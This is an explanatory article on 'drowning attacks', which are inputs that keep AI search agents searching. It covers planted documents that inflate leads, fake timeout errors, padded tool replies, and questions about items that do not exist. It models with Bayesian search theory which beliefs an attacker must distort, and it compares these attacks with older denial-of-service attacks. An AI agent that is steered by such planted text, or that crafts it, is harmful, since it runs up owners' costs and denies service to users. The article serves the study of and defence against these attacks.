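# Drowning attacks: prompts that keep AI search agents searching until their resources run out

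## What a drowning attack is and how a search agent works

A drowning attack is an input that keeps an AI search agent searching without reaching its stopping point. A search agent is a language model that repeatedly searches, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. Companies use these agents to search their own documents and databases, and consumer products use them to search the web. Every extra search takes computing time and usually costs the agent's owner money, because the model has to process the results. The extra searches do damage even if the attacker steals no data and the agent gives no false answer.

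A search agent's weak point is its decision to stop. An ordinary database query ends when the database has processed it, but a search agent often stops only when the model judges that it has enough information. *LoopTrap* (2026), a study of attacks on that judgement, describes agents that reason, act and assess their own progress until they consider the task complete. Malicious text in the agent's input can distort this assessment, so that the agent treats a finished task as unfinished and continues.

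### One question, from plan to answer

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of ordinary work for such a system, in which an analyst asks it to find anomalies in fourth-quarter sales by region. The agent can reach event logs, a policy document on data handling and a company warehouse of relational tables. It makes a plan, runs a series of database queries and Python scripts, reads files, and returns a chart, a table or a short report. The details below are invented but fit that outline.

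The agent plans to find the sales figures, total them by region, look for anything odd and explain it. Its first query returns eleven tables with "sales" in the name, and it picks one that looks current. A second query totals the quarter and shows the northern region down 30% in November. The agent could report the fall and stop, but the fall might be a real drop in sales or a gap in the records, so the model decides to look further. A third query, to the event logs, finds three days of failed uploads from the north. A fourth shows that nobody loaded the missing data later. The model judges that this explains the fall and writes its answer.

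That run took four search rounds. A search round is one pass of the loop, in which the agent sends a query, reads the results, and decides what to do next. The analyst's request didn't set the number of rounds, and the agent could not have written the fourth query before reading the results of the third.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on agents that research a question and write a report. It treats dependence on what the agent has just read as the special feature of planning. After each reading, the planner can follow up, switch perspective, read further into one source or stop. Whoever wrote the text therefore has some influence over what the agent does next. Only nine of the 34 security studies that Luo and colleagues coded (26.5%) involve the planning stage. Stopping is a planning decision, so drowning attacks fall in a part of the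 field that few researchers have worked on.

Fan-out is the number of new searches or subtasks that one search result leads to. In the sales example it was about one. If every result leads to three more, the list of open tasks gets longer with each round. The stopping rule is what ends the loop, and it is either the model's own judgement or a budget. A budget is a limit, enforced by software outside the model, on rounds, tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for), time, data scanned or money.

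A simulation by the security company Forcepoint compared the two stopping rules. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports that a research assistant without a budget met a poisoned source that led it into an excessive number of subtopics. It made 500 tool calls, the most the simulation allowed, at a simulated cost of $10. An assistant with a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic cut-off made one call, for $0.02. Forcepoint chose the call ceiling and the price of two cents per call, and it used a simulated lookup instead of a live website, so the dollar figures are not measurements.

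### Why single-pass retrieval cannot drown

Many company chatbots use a simpler design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents for the question and places them in the model's input, and the model answers from them. Basic RAG searches only once, using the user's question as the query. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, RAG has one retrieval round per question, agentic search has several, and deep research has tens to hundreds. Because a system with a single retrieval never decides whether to search again, an attacker has no such decision to influence. Given the sales question, a RAG system would fetch, say, ten passages and answer from those ten, well or badly.

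Like any other LLM system, a RAG system can still use excessive resources by producing long output, which the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the most direct route to excess consumption. *Clawdrain* (2026), a paper on agents that call chains of tools, lists several attacks of this type on a single model call. One of them, OverThink, plants computationally demanding decoy problems in content that the system retrieves, and the model then spends hidden reasoning on them. OverThink resembles a drowning attack because it relies on retrieval, but it isn't one because it does not need a second search.

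Researchers usually report an amplification factor, which is the amount of resources an attacked run uses divided by the amount the same task uses without the attack. A factor of ten can mean ten times as many searches, or one answer ten times as long. The two need different remedies, because a cap on output length does little to stop an agent that writes short queries for hours.

### What a data lake adds

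A data lake is a large store of files and tables in many formats, usually incompletely catalogued. Even without an attack, several of its ordinary properties give an agent good reasons to keep searching.

The agent sees only what its queries return. According to Wang and colleagues, it also has little information about how large the tables are or how their values are distributed, so it cannot easily estimate how many resources a query will use before running it. For example, they note that a few skewed values in a column shared by two tables can increase the resources needed to join them by orders of magnitude. Each search then uses more resources, though the number of searches may stay the same.

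Poor cataloguing adds rounds to a search. If a file has an uninformative name and no description, the agent has to open it to learn what it holds, which takes another step in the loop. Near-duplicates could also add rounds. A company may keep the original export of its sales figures, a corrected copy, and a third version made for a presentation, all with slightly different totals. A careful analyst would try to find out which one to use.

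It is less clear whether agents try to settle conflicts between sources. In their audit of six systems, Wang and colleagues describe the opposite weakness. When two sources conflict and no policy ranks them, the agent picks one without any rule and quickly produces a wrong answer. Near-duplicates would help a drowning attack only against an agent that tries to settle the conflict.

The agent has no quick way to confirm that something is absent. Suppose the analyst asks whether the company ever signed a contract with a certain supplier. Finding a signed contract would settle the matter, but failing to find one would not, because the contract may have been scanned without searchable text, or the supplier may have traded under another name at the time. Unless there is a complete register of contracts to check, the agent could be certain only by reading every file. At twenty files per round,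 that would take 100,000 rounds for a lake of two million files. In practice an agent has to stop long before that, when it judges that it has looked hard enough. An attacker can exploit this by asking about something that never existed.

### Who can attack, and from where

The simplest attacker is the user who writes the question. Wang and colleagues' threat model includes an internal user, malicious or with a compromised account, who submits prompts over several turns and observes what comes back. This attacker can see which questions produce long runs and adjust. An employee or a subscriber on a flat fee pays nothing extra for a long run, so somebody with a grudge against the owner can do damage just by typing a question. But the request normally arrives under an account that the owner can trace and block.

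An attacker who can place a document in the store influences the agent less directly, usually through indirect prompt injection, which means planting text in content the agent will read in order to change what it does. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) lists websites, APIs and shared documents as possible channels. On the open web, Luo and colleagues distinguish attackers who publish their own pages from those who edit other people's popular pages, such as forum threads. The second group's task is easier because those pages already rank well in search results. In a company, the channel might be a supplier's upload or a customer's support ticket.

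A single file from this attacker can affect every later run that retrieves it. In the scenario that Wang and colleagues consider most often, a benign employee triggers the attack with an ordinary prompt, so the logs would show the employee's name, which helps hide the attacker. However, the attacker usually does not know what people will ask, and the file has no effect unless a query retrieves it.

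The planted text does not have to contain a command. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher behind the simulation, told SC Media that the source in her scenario returns an inflated list of related topics, and the agent follows its own instructions to investigate related items. This is a problem for filters that look for hidden instructions. Luo and colleagues found that injection detection failed against an attack of theirs that introduced a fictitious evaluation metric and contained no instructions. That attack changed what an agent recommended, not how long it searched, so it is evidence only for the point about filters.

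The third position belongs to someone who controls a tool's replies, for example the operator of a search service or of a database connector. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a paper on defences against resource exhaustion, tests three attacks that act around tool calls:

- false timeout errors, with an instruction to retry the operation;
- tool replies padded with repetitive text;
- extra messages after tool calls that encourage the agent to retain complete records, so that its input keeps growing.

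Only the false errors directly make the agent repeat its steps, while the other two make each step use more resources. An attacker who controls a tool does not have to wait for the right query, because every call passes through the tool. A provider that charges by the call would also earn money from the retries. Controlling the tool requires the most access. Luo and colleagues place attackers who control search services, crawlers or tool servers in their strongest class, and none of their 34 studies examines such an attacker.

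### Slow service, large bills and missing answers

A runaway agent can do harm without an attacker. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop. In under an hour it sent over 15,000 API calls, each of them expensive. The loop ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted active business transactions. The article does not describe the calls as searches, so the case illustrates the consequences of a loop rather than a drowning attack.

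That incident involved both a large bill and a disrupted service, but either can happen without the other. A cloud service that adds capacity automatically may stay fast for everyone while the charges mount. A company that runs its agent on its own fixed hardware may see no extra invoice, but its other users wait. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent can exhaust a database enough to deny service to people using it at the same time.

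A denial-of-wallet attack harms its victim by running up a bill, whether or not the service goes down. Usage varies, and in SC Media's account of Singh's work, the term means using a compromised key to flood a pay-per-token service with requests.

An attack can also raise the bill without stopping the agent from completing its task. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) reports on a study, *Beyond Max Tokens*, in which an attack did this by drawing agents into long chains of tool calls. An owner who checks only the quality of the answers would not notice. These are borderline cases of drowning attacks, because the attack delays the end of the run but doesn't prevent it.

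The remaining harm is that the agent gives up without answering, often because it has reached its budget. A limit of twenty rounds caps the bill, but if the agent has found nothing by then, the analyst gets an apology or half a report. That mostly defeats an attacker who wanted to run up costs, but it suits one who wanted a question to go unanswered, such as one about a defective product or an embarrassing contract. Luo and colleagues define a security goal of "availability and cost", under which nobody should be able to push an agent into unbounded loops or costs far beyond what the task needs. An agent that reaches its budget and stops without an answer would still meet that goal as they word it.

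### The name and the nearest official description

"Drowning attack" has no known origin and no standard definition in the research literature. One plausible source is *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a paper by the AI company Scale AI on military uses of agents. It has a page on how opponents could defeat such systems, but the term does not appear there. The closest wording is that opponents will aim "to mislead and saturate". The page then lists planted instructions, compromised models, exploitation of the agent's tools and physical decoys as methods, but does not include exhausting the agent's resources. The DROWN attack on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, is unrelated.

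Research on drowning attacks appears under other names. *LoopTrap* uses "termination poisoning", which applies to any agent that judges its own progress, whether or not it searches. Wang and colleagues call the attacker's goal "Drain", and they also apply the term to single queries that use a lot of resources. Forcepoint uses "agent-tool fan-out", a term from the security organisation OWASP, which files it under unbounded consumption, sixth on its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications.

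The closest official description of a drowning attack is *Agentic Resource Consumption* (AML.T0034.002), an entry in ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It covers adversaries who coerce an agent into making tool calls that require heavy computation, waste resources and use up API budgets. They may use prompt injection or poison the data in the agent's tools. The entry lists unnecessary API queries, excessive query fan-outs and large numbers of distinct tool calls, all of which can occur in a drowning attack. One of its examples is an instruction to get current information from the internet instead of using local data.

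The rest of the entry goes well beyond search. It includes orders to summarise the same text a thousand times or translate a paragraph into fifty languages, which cost money through output alone. It also includes self-delegation loops, in which the agent keeps giving itself new tasks, and requests for code that never finishes running. MITRE lists stack overflows and system stalls among the results. A self-delegation loop counts as a drowning attack only if the new tasks are searches.

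## Theory: why a search may not stop and what it costs

Anyone who looks for something that may not exist has to decide when to give up. Operations researchers studied this decision decades before language models, usually for lost objects that might not be in the area searched. Their models assume a searcher who calculates probabilities, whereas a search agent decides in text, normally without calculating anything. The model in this section is therefore an illustration. It shows when an ideal searcher would stop and which false beliefs would keep even that searcher going.

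### When another search pays

The searcher starts with a belief q, which is the chance that the item exists somewhere in the store. If the item exists, each search finds it with chance r. A failed search is evidence that the item is absent, so the belief falls with every failure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the belief after k failures:

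belief = q(1 − r)^k ÷ [q(1 − r)^k + 1 − q]

The numerator is the chance that the item exists and all k searches have missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the item does not exist. Another search is worthwhile as long as the belief that the item exists, multiplied by r and by the item's value, exceeds the cost of the search.

Suppose an agent is looking for the supplier contract from the previous section. It starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the contract exists (q = 0.5), and then ten searches fail. If each search had a 30% chance of finding an existing contract, the agent's belief that it exists should fall to about 0.03. With a 3% chance per search, it should fall only to about 0.42. If the contract is worth 100 times the cost of a search, the agent should give up after 10 failures in the first case and after 23 in the second.

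Half of this rule comes from *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968), which proves that an optimal searcher looking for an object in one of several boxes never stops while searching some box is worthwhile on its own. The other half, that the searcher should stop as soon as the next search is no longer worthwhile, holds in the contract example because every failure lowers the belief, so later searches would be worth even less. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) derives a similar rule for a class of problems called monotone. There, the searcher needs to look only one step ahead and stops once the result it could fall back on reaches a cutoff.

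When an agent has many places to look, as in a data lake, planning only one search ahead can be a mistake. Ross gives an example with two boxes, where every search costs 50 and the object is worth 100. The object has a 40% chance of being in the first box, where a search always finds it if it is there. It has a 60% chance of being in the second, where a search finds it only 65% of the time. A first search returns 40 on average in the first box and 39 in the second, so neither covers its cost. Yet a plan to search the first box once and then the second up to twice makes an average profit of 2.15. A searcher who planned only one or two searches ahead would quit and miss that profit. An honest agent can therefore have good reason to continue after several unpromising searches, which makes it harder for an owner to recognise an attack from the early rounds.

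Deciding when to stop is even harder if the object may be somewhere the searcher cannot look. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* studies this case with search costs, a chance of overlooking the object, and a penalty for stopping without finding it. Researchers already knew the best order in which to search the locations, but not the best time to stop. The paper finds a stopping rule only under a restriction on the size of the penalty. Deciding when to stop can therefore be harder than deciding where to look, even for a searcher who knows every probability and cost.

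### Beliefs that keep a searcher going

An attacker can target any quantity in the model. An effective input makes the item seem certain to exist, makes each failed search seem uninformative, makes completeness seem essential, or hides how much of the agent's resources further searching would use.

The starting belief has the largest effect. The table shows how many failed searches the ideal searcher makes before giving up, again for an item worth 100 times the cost of a search.

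| Starting belief that the item exists | Each search finds it 30% of the time | Each search finds it 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 23 |
| 99% | 23 | 174 |
| 100% | never stops | never stops |

In the bottom row, failures do not change the belief, because a searcher who is certain that the item exists can only conclude that it has not found the item yet. Ross proved a version of this for several boxes. If the object is certainly in one of them, and searches use few enough resources relative to their chance of success and the reward, an optimal searcher continues until it finds the object. This policy is sensible when the certainty is justified, and at a 3% success rate the search takes 33 rounds on average, but if the item does not exist, the search never ends.

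A request that nobody can satisfy exploits this policy if the input also makes the agent certain that the item exists. An agent that starts at even odds gives up after 10 or 23 searches. The certainty can come from the wording of the request or from a planted document that refers to the missing one. For example, a question might ask for the date of a contract as if the contract were known to exist. An agent that treats the item's existence as an open question is much better protected, even if it is no better at searching.

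Making failures seem uninformative prolongs the search only up to a point. In the top row of the table, the weaker search leads to more rounds, but at a success rate of 2% the first search only breaks even, and below that an ideal searcher would not start. The attacker therefore needs past failures to look uninformative while the next search still looks promising.

Uncertainty about the search tool can create that combination. Tatsuno and Kisi (1982) studied when to stop looking for an object that is probably, but not surely, in an area, using a sensor whose power to detect it depends on circumstances. A search agent faces a similar problem because it rarely knows whether its query was good. Suppose it considers success rates of 30% and 3% equally likely. After ten failures, it puts the probability that the contract exists at about 0.28, compared with 0.03 for a searcher who knows that the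 rate is 30%. If the contract does exist, there is a 96% chance that the agent's success rate is only 3%. Rewording the query and trying again then looks like good practice, and the agent can repeat that reasoning after the next ten failures.

Contradictions that never resolve have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks for a defect rate in both SQL, the usual language for database queries, and Python, and asks the agent to confirm that the results match. There are 37 defects in 1,000 items. SQL divides whole numbers and drops the fraction, so it returns 0, while Python returns 0.037. An agent that does not recognise the cause mistakes this for a disagreement about the data and keeps rerunning the analysis. Each rerun produces the same two numbers, but another check always seems likely to settle the difference. This depends on a diligent agent, and many of the systems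 that Wang and colleagues tested skipped the second calculation or settled early on one of the results.

An input that describes an incomplete answer as dangerous or worthless raises the value of success in the model because, as Ross points out, a penalty for stopping empty-handed has the same effect as adding that amount to the reward. The number of failures the searcher accepts rises by a smaller factor than the stakes. If the stakes become ten times higher, the searcher with even odds accepts 16 failures instead of 10 at the higher success rate, and 111 instead of 23 at the lower one. The searcher's belief falls so quickly after repeated failures that a larger reward makes up for only a limited number of them.

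A demand for exhaustive proof goes further, because it changes what counts as finished. Suppose the agent reads files one after another and never overlooks anything. If it starts with even odds that the contract exists, it must read about 99% of the files before its belief falls to 1%. Reading the whole lake of two million files takes 100,000 rounds, so reaching that point takes about 99,000. Wang and colleagues describe an even less bounded request, in which the agent must list every transaction that might need review and keep refining the list until nothing is missing. In each round the agent loosens a threshold and joins another table, so the set it is trying to complete keeps growing.

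An agent with a usable answer can also become harder to satisfy. In *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, evidence that better results are available can raise the searcher's cutoff for stopping and never lowers it. If the fallback is poor enough, the searcher continues whatever it believes about the remaining results. A planted remark that a fuller record exists elsewhere could raise an agent's cutoff in the same way, though the paper is purely theoretical and includes no tests on agents.

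The remaining feature is hidden cost. A searcher who thinks that searching is free has no reason to stop, because the believed chance that the object is there never falls to zero. Ross shows that free searches can also crowd out a useful one. In his example, one box is free to search but has only a 10% chance of holding the object, while a second costs 1 to search and has a 90% chance. The object is worth 10. Adding another free search always improves a plan slightly, so a searcher who keeps adding them never makes the paid search and earns 1 on average. A plan that eventually includes the paid search earns about 9. A drowned agent could similarly keep running keyword queries that use few resources and put off the one resource-intensive step that would answer the question.

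In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to compare every customer with every similar customer in a table of 30 million rows. The agent may try to match the table against itself, which involves up to 450 trillion pairs. This is one search that takes a lot of computation rather than a longer series of searches, but the cause is the same. The agent has no estimate of the resources required, so it can't weigh them against the value of continuing.

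When leads multiply, each one seems to need few resources, and the agent does not see the total when it decides to follow one. The order in which it follows them makes this worse. Ross proved that when the reward is the same in every box, an optimal searcher either stops or looks in the box with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. Such a searcher would therefore follow a planted lead that seems likely and quick before a real one that seems doubtful or slow. Wang and colleagues call this family of attacks "search space trapping", which includes requests with many low-value branches and requests that lead the agent back to searches it has already made.

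The model does not cover one kind of failure, because it assumes that the searcher recognises the item when it finds it. An agent under one of the *LoopTrap* attacks may keep searching when it already has the answer, and more accurate beliefs about what the store contains would not help it stop.

### Why later rounds cost more

The number of rounds is only part of the bill. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software normally resends the instructions, the question and all earlier results in every round. If the first round has c input tokens and each round adds d tokens of queries and results, the second round has c + d, the third has c + 2d, and so on. The total input for n rounds is:

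n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2

If the first input is 2,000 tokens and each round adds 4,000 tokens to the next input, five rounds use 50,000 input tokens in total and 100 rounds use 20 million. The agent makes 20 times as many searches in the longer run but processes 400 times as many input tokens.

Under the formula, doubling the length of every result roughly doubles the total, but doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples it. An attacker who can only pad the agent's tool replies therefore gains much less than one who can keep it searching.

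Stevens Institute of Technology gives a smaller example in an article on the costs of agents. The first turn has 100 input tokens and 100 output tokens, and each later turn adds the same amounts and resends the history. According to the article, a loop of ten cycles can use 50 times the tokens of a single pass. With the turn sizes in the example, ten turns would use 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, or 55 times the 200 tokens of the first turn.

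Two common techniques reduce the growth. With caching, the model provider stores the part of the input it has already processed and charges less when the agent sends it again. With trimming, the agent's software deletes or summarises old results to keep the input below a fixed size. The table compares them for the same agent. It assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that trimming holds the input at 22,000 tokens, enough for the original request and five results.

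| Method | 5 rounds | 100 rounds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend everything at full price | 50,000 | 20 million | 400 times |
| Caching, counted in full-price tokens | 21,200 | 2.4 million | 111 times |
| Trimming to 22,000 tokens | 50,000 | 2.1 million | 43 times |

Caching makes the long run about 88% cheaper, but the cost still grows faster than the number of rounds because each round adds a charge for the whole history. With trimming, the cost grows in proportion to the number of rounds once the input reaches its maximum size. A long run requires some trimming, because in this example a model that accepts at most 200,000 tokens would run out of room after round 50.

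During an attack, trimming may lead an agent to repeat failed searches because it no longer has a record of them. In the stopping model, the agent has lost the evidence that should have lowered its belief. A short list of past queries and their outcomes would preserve most of that evidence while adding little to the input. Trimming also reduces the savings from caching, because a cache works only while the beginning of the input stays the same, and deleting old results changes it.

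In an example SC Media quotes from the OWASP (2026) risk list, the cost of a turn climbs from roughly $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by turn 100. The quotation includes only these two figures, but resending the context makes the cost rise steadily, which brings the total to about $25. If every turn had cost as much as the first, the total would have been $0.10.

The figures are steep but plausible. A 500-fold rise over 100 turns means that each turn adds about five times as much text as the first request contained, which can happen when a one-line question brings back several pages of results. By comparison, the agent that starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 4,000 per turn has a 199-fold rise. OWASP also warns of bills in the hundreds of dollars across many sessions, and a dozen sessions at $25 would come to $300. The example is an illustration, not a measurement, and it applies to any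 long session, whether or not the turns are searches.

### How leads multiply

The formula for resent context assumes that the agent runs one search after another. Fan-out, where each result leads to several more searches, adds a second kind of growth because the number of searches multiplies at each level. If every result contains five leads and the agent follows them four levels deep, it makes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 searches, 80% of them at the last level. With two leads per result it would make 31 searches, and with one it would make 5.

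An agent tends to run out of leads if its searches yield fewer than one new lead each on average. At 0.8 new leads per search, the whole tree has five searches on average. Above one, the list of open tasks tends to grow as the agent works. With five leads per result, an agent that has completed 100 searches has 401 waiting. If it stops only when its list is empty, it is then further from stopping than when it began. Unlike the stopping rule in the model, this rule does not depend on the value of a lead.

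Real searches usually grow more slowly, because leads overlap. Ten articles on the same subject cite many of the same sources, and an agent that records what it has read can skip the repeats. An attacker avoids the overlap by making every planted lead look new. Jyotika Singh, whose Forcepoint simulation had this structure, told SC Media that without its limit on calls the cost could be orders of magnitude higher than $10. Simple arithmetic supports her claim. If each result has five leads, and each call costs two cents as in her simulation, four levels would cost about $16, five levels $78 and six levels $391.

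How fan-out and growing context combine depends on the agent's design. If one agent ran all 781 searches and kept every result in its input, the earlier formula would give 1.2 billion tokens, although the input would exceed three million tokens by the end. Many research systems instead give each branch to a separate copy of the agent, which receives only the results on its own path. The same tree then uses about 13 million tokens. The copies can also work at the same time, so the tree takes five stages instead of 781. If each stage lasts 30 seconds, the run takes two and a half minutes. Splitting up the work makes the attack much cheaper for the agent's owner but gives the owner less time to notice it.

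### If every agent has a limit

No real search runs forever. The model can accept only so much text, connections time out, providers impose quotas, and most owners cap spending. In practice, "never stops" means "runs until something else stops it", and the calculations that assume no limit describe a situation that few owners would allow.

The objection is correct about the endless search, but an attacker does not need one. An attacked run uses all the rounds the limit allows, so the damage depends on how far the limit exceeds what ordinary questions need. Suppose a typical question takes five rounds and the hardest legitimate question takes 50, so the owner sets the limit at 50. With the token sizes used earlier, an attack that reaches the limit uses five million input tokens, 100 times as many as a typical run. A limit of ten rounds would reduce that to four times, but it would also cut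 off every legitimate question that needs more than ten. The owner has to choose between these losses, and better information about which questions need a long search would help more than a different limit.

A limit on each run also does not limit the number of runs. *tianpan.co's Token Amplification*, a practitioner's blog post, argues that attackers adapt to a session cap by treating it as a spending target and using exactly what it permits over thousands of requests. The post offers no experiment to support this claim, but at $2 per million input tokens, one run at the 50-round limit costs $10, so a thousand such runs cost $10,000 without any of them exceeding the limit. An attacker who submits the requests directly has to send all thousand, possibly under an account with its own quota, while one who plants a document only needs it to appear in a thousand searches by other people.

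The limit must also cover the total resources a session uses and take effect while the session is still running. In OWASP's example, no single request triggers a rate limit because each stays within its own budget, but the session as a whole becomes expensive. A cap on the number of rounds counts a round of 2,000 tokens the same as a round of 200,000. Microsoft notes that a monthly cap takes effect only after the month's spending has been totalled, when the run that overspent has already finished. A fan-out run that lasts a few minutes could use most of a month's allowance before the cap took effect, and the agent's ordinary users might then have no service until the next month.

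## Comparison with older denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack makes a computer service slow, unavailable or too expensive to run. The best-known kind is a flood, in which the attacker sends so many requests that the service runs out of bandwidth or connections. Owners defend against floods by limiting the rate of requests, filtering traffic and buying spare capacity. The other kind uses only a few requests, which take few resources to send but many to serve.

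Drowning attacks belong to the second kind. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow down machine-learning systems, names attacks that exploit hash-table collisions and regular expressions as the closest older parallels. In all of these, a request of ordinary size passes filters that count requests or measure their length, and the expensive work happens inside the service. *Denial of Wallet in AI* (Golan, 2024) similarly notes that a rate limit on an agent treats ten simple requests the same as ten that each start a long workflow.

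The older attacks are useful evidence because programmers have had decades to fix the weaknesses they exploit. A fix would also work for a search agent only if the agent shares the feature that made the fix possible.

### Hash-table collisions

A hash table stores items so that a program can find them quickly. The program computes a number, called a hash, from each item and uses it to choose one of many buckets. Normally each bucket holds only a few items, so adding another is quick and takes about the same time whatever the table's size. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program may have to compare each new item with all the earlier ones. Adding n items then takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about four billion for 90,000 items.

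Crosby and Wallach showed in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003) that an attacker can cause this deliberately. The attacker must know the hash function, control the items and deliver enough of them. For one version of Perl, 30 minutes of computing produced 46 short strings that could be joined in any order without changing the hash. Joining them in threes gave about 97,000 colliding strings. Perl took 6,506 seconds to store 90,000 of them, about 2 MB of text. A later version with a different hash function stored the same strings in under two seconds, so they were slow to store only with the hash function they were built for.

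The damage varied between programs. Bro, which monitors network traffic for intrusions, normally handled about 1,200 packets per second on the test machine, but only 24 per second under attack. An attacker using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem could make Bro miss 71% of its traffic. The web cache Squid took only 38% longer to process colliding addresses than random ones.

The fix is to choose the hash function at random when the program starts and keep it secret, so that the attacker cannot calculate collisions in advance. In Crosby and Wallach's preliminary tests, Perl scripts with such a function ran within 10% of their usual speed. Perl soon adopted randomised hashing, but many other languages followed only in 2011 and 2012, after Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde demonstrated the same attack on PHP, Java, Python and others.

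Some programs used limits instead. The Apache web server accepts 100 header fields per request by default, too few for the slow behaviour to matter. Daniel Bernstein's DNS cache, which stores the addresses of websites, stops after checking 100 entries in a bucket and treats the item as absent. Missing a stored address does little harm, because the cache can fetch it again from its source. A search agent that stops after 100 rounds usually has no such fallback, and it may wrongly report that a contract does not exist.

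A limit also has to be low enough to prevent overload. Linux capped the size of one of its network tables, but Florian Weimer told Crosby and Wallach that 400 packets per second could still overload a server with four processors.

### Patterns, documents and queries that expand

Like hash tables, regular expressions and some sorting methods have a bad worst case, according to *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, a page of advice for programmers. A regular expression is a pattern for matching text, such as the format of an email address. Many programs test a text by trying one way to fit the pattern, then going back to try another if it fails. When a pattern has one repetition inside another, each extra character can double the number of ways to try. An attacker who types 30 characters that almost match can then cause more than 500 million attempts, and 40 characters can cause more than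 500 billion.

Ken Thompson published a method in 1968 that avoids the problem by following all the possibilities at once, so that matching time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Google's RE2 software uses this method but lacks a few features. Older matching software is still common, and it can fail even without an attacker. In July 2019, a regular expression in one of Cloudflare's own firewall rules caused a 27-minute outage of its network, which carries traffic for many websites.

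XML, a format for structured documents, lets a document define an abbreviation, called an entity, and use it inside the definition of another. In the "billion laughs" attack, each of nine definitions refers ten times to the one before. A file of less than a kilobyte then expands to a billion copies of a three-letter word, or about 3 GB of text. Most applications do not need custom entities and can refuse any document that defines them.

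Other applications limit the expansion itself. Since 2021 the XML parser Expat has by default stopped processing a document when the expanded text exceeds 8 MB and is more than 100 times the size of the original. A similar limit would be hard to apply to a search agent, because an honest user with a short question would exceed it immediately. The ordinary five-round run in the previous section processes 50,000 tokens, perhaps 2,500 times the length of the question.

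Databases let clients request large results in a few words. GraphQL is a query language in which the client specifies the nested data to return. A request for 100 authors, 100 books by each author, 100 reviews of each book and 100 replies to each review fits in a few lines, but it can cover more than 100 million records. The server can multiply these numbers before running the query and reject it if the total is too high. Many services also limit the depth of nesting. A company that writes every query for its own app can reject any query that its programmers haven't registered.

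The resources an SQL query will use are harder to calculate, because they depend on what the tables contain. Database software estimates them in advance, but the estimate can be badly wrong, so administrators also set time limits. A search agent's resource use is harder still to predict. Even with a perfect estimate for the agent's next query, the owner would not know how many more queries it will decide to make after reading the result.

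### Crawler traps

The closest older parallel to an endless search is the crawler trap. A web crawler downloads pages and follows the links on them to more pages. A trap is a part of a website that generates new links endlessly, and many traps are created by accident. The usual example is an online calendar with a link to the next month on every page. A short script can produce such a calendar, and the website needs almost no computation to generate each page, while the crawler has to download, process and perhaps store it.

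A web crawler following links through an endless online calendar seems to make progress at each step, as an agent does in a drowning attack. The page for March 2087 has an address the crawler has never seen, and nothing on it shows that the page for April will be useless. Crawlers can compare pages to detect near-duplicates, and rewrite addresses in a standard form to detect when many of them lead to the same page. Neither method works against a site that produces different text every time, so crawlers also limit how many pages they take from each site and how many links deep they go, and they visit promising sites first.

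Limits suit a crawler better than a search agent. A crawler loses little by leaving one site early, because it has millions of others to visit and can return later, whereas a search agent that stops early may fail to answer the only question it was given. The resources a crawler needs per page also don't grow as the run continues, but an agent that resends its earlier results has to process more text each round.

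Website owners have begun to set traps deliberately. In March 2025 Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which wastes the resources of crawlers that ignore a site's rules by leading them through linked pages of AI-generated text. A search agent could also enter such a maze, but it normally chooses pages by relevance and does not follow every link. Evidence about crawlers therefore does not show how long a search agent would stay.

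### Denial of wallet in the cloud

Denial of wallet began with cloud services that add capacity automatically and charge for use. Christofer Hoff described the problem in 2008 as "economic denial of sustainability". "Denial of wallet" later became a common term for attacks on serverless computing, in which the provider charges for each run of a small program. Daniel Kelly, Frank Glavin and Enda Barrett analyzed it formally in 2021.

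These attacks still relied mostly on large numbers of requests. If a million one-second runs cost the owner $17, an attacker needs about 59 million requests to add $1,000 to the bill. The agent in the previous section costs $10 per run of 50 rounds, so adding the same amount takes 100 requests. Request quotas, spending alerts and limits on simultaneous runs can stop the first attack, but the second can stay under the same request quota.

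Golan now uses "denial of wallet" for AI systems and describes this difference as amplification inside the workflow. One of his examples is an agent that continuously retrieves new data "with no natural endpoint", which is close to a definition of drowning. His article comes from a company that sells AI security products, and it includes no measurements. He recommends limiting steps, tool calls, retries and depth as well as requests.

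### Sponge examples and their successors

In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues extended denial of service to machine-learning models themselves with sponge examples, inputs that maximise the energy a neural network uses or the time it takes to respond. They found these inputs by automated search, trying many and keeping those that used the most energy or took the longest, so they did not need to find a flaw in the code.

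According to Gu and colleagues, sponge examples often increased the energy use and delay of language models by about 30 times. In one test on a real translation service, the response time rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Most of the effect on language models came from making them process and generate more tokens. The rest came from inputs that left fewer zeros in the network's calculations for some hardware to skip. The effect on image models was smaller. A later study could not reproduce the original results and found an increase of at most about 3% on the image classifiers it tested.

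Later attacks targeted a model's stopping point more directly. A translation model writes one token at a time until it produces an end marker. The NMTSloth attack delayed that marker by changing as little as one character of the input, which increased processing time by 85% to 3,153%. As with limits on search rounds, the increase depended on how far the output limit exceeded normal use. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 had a maximum output of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than a typical translation.

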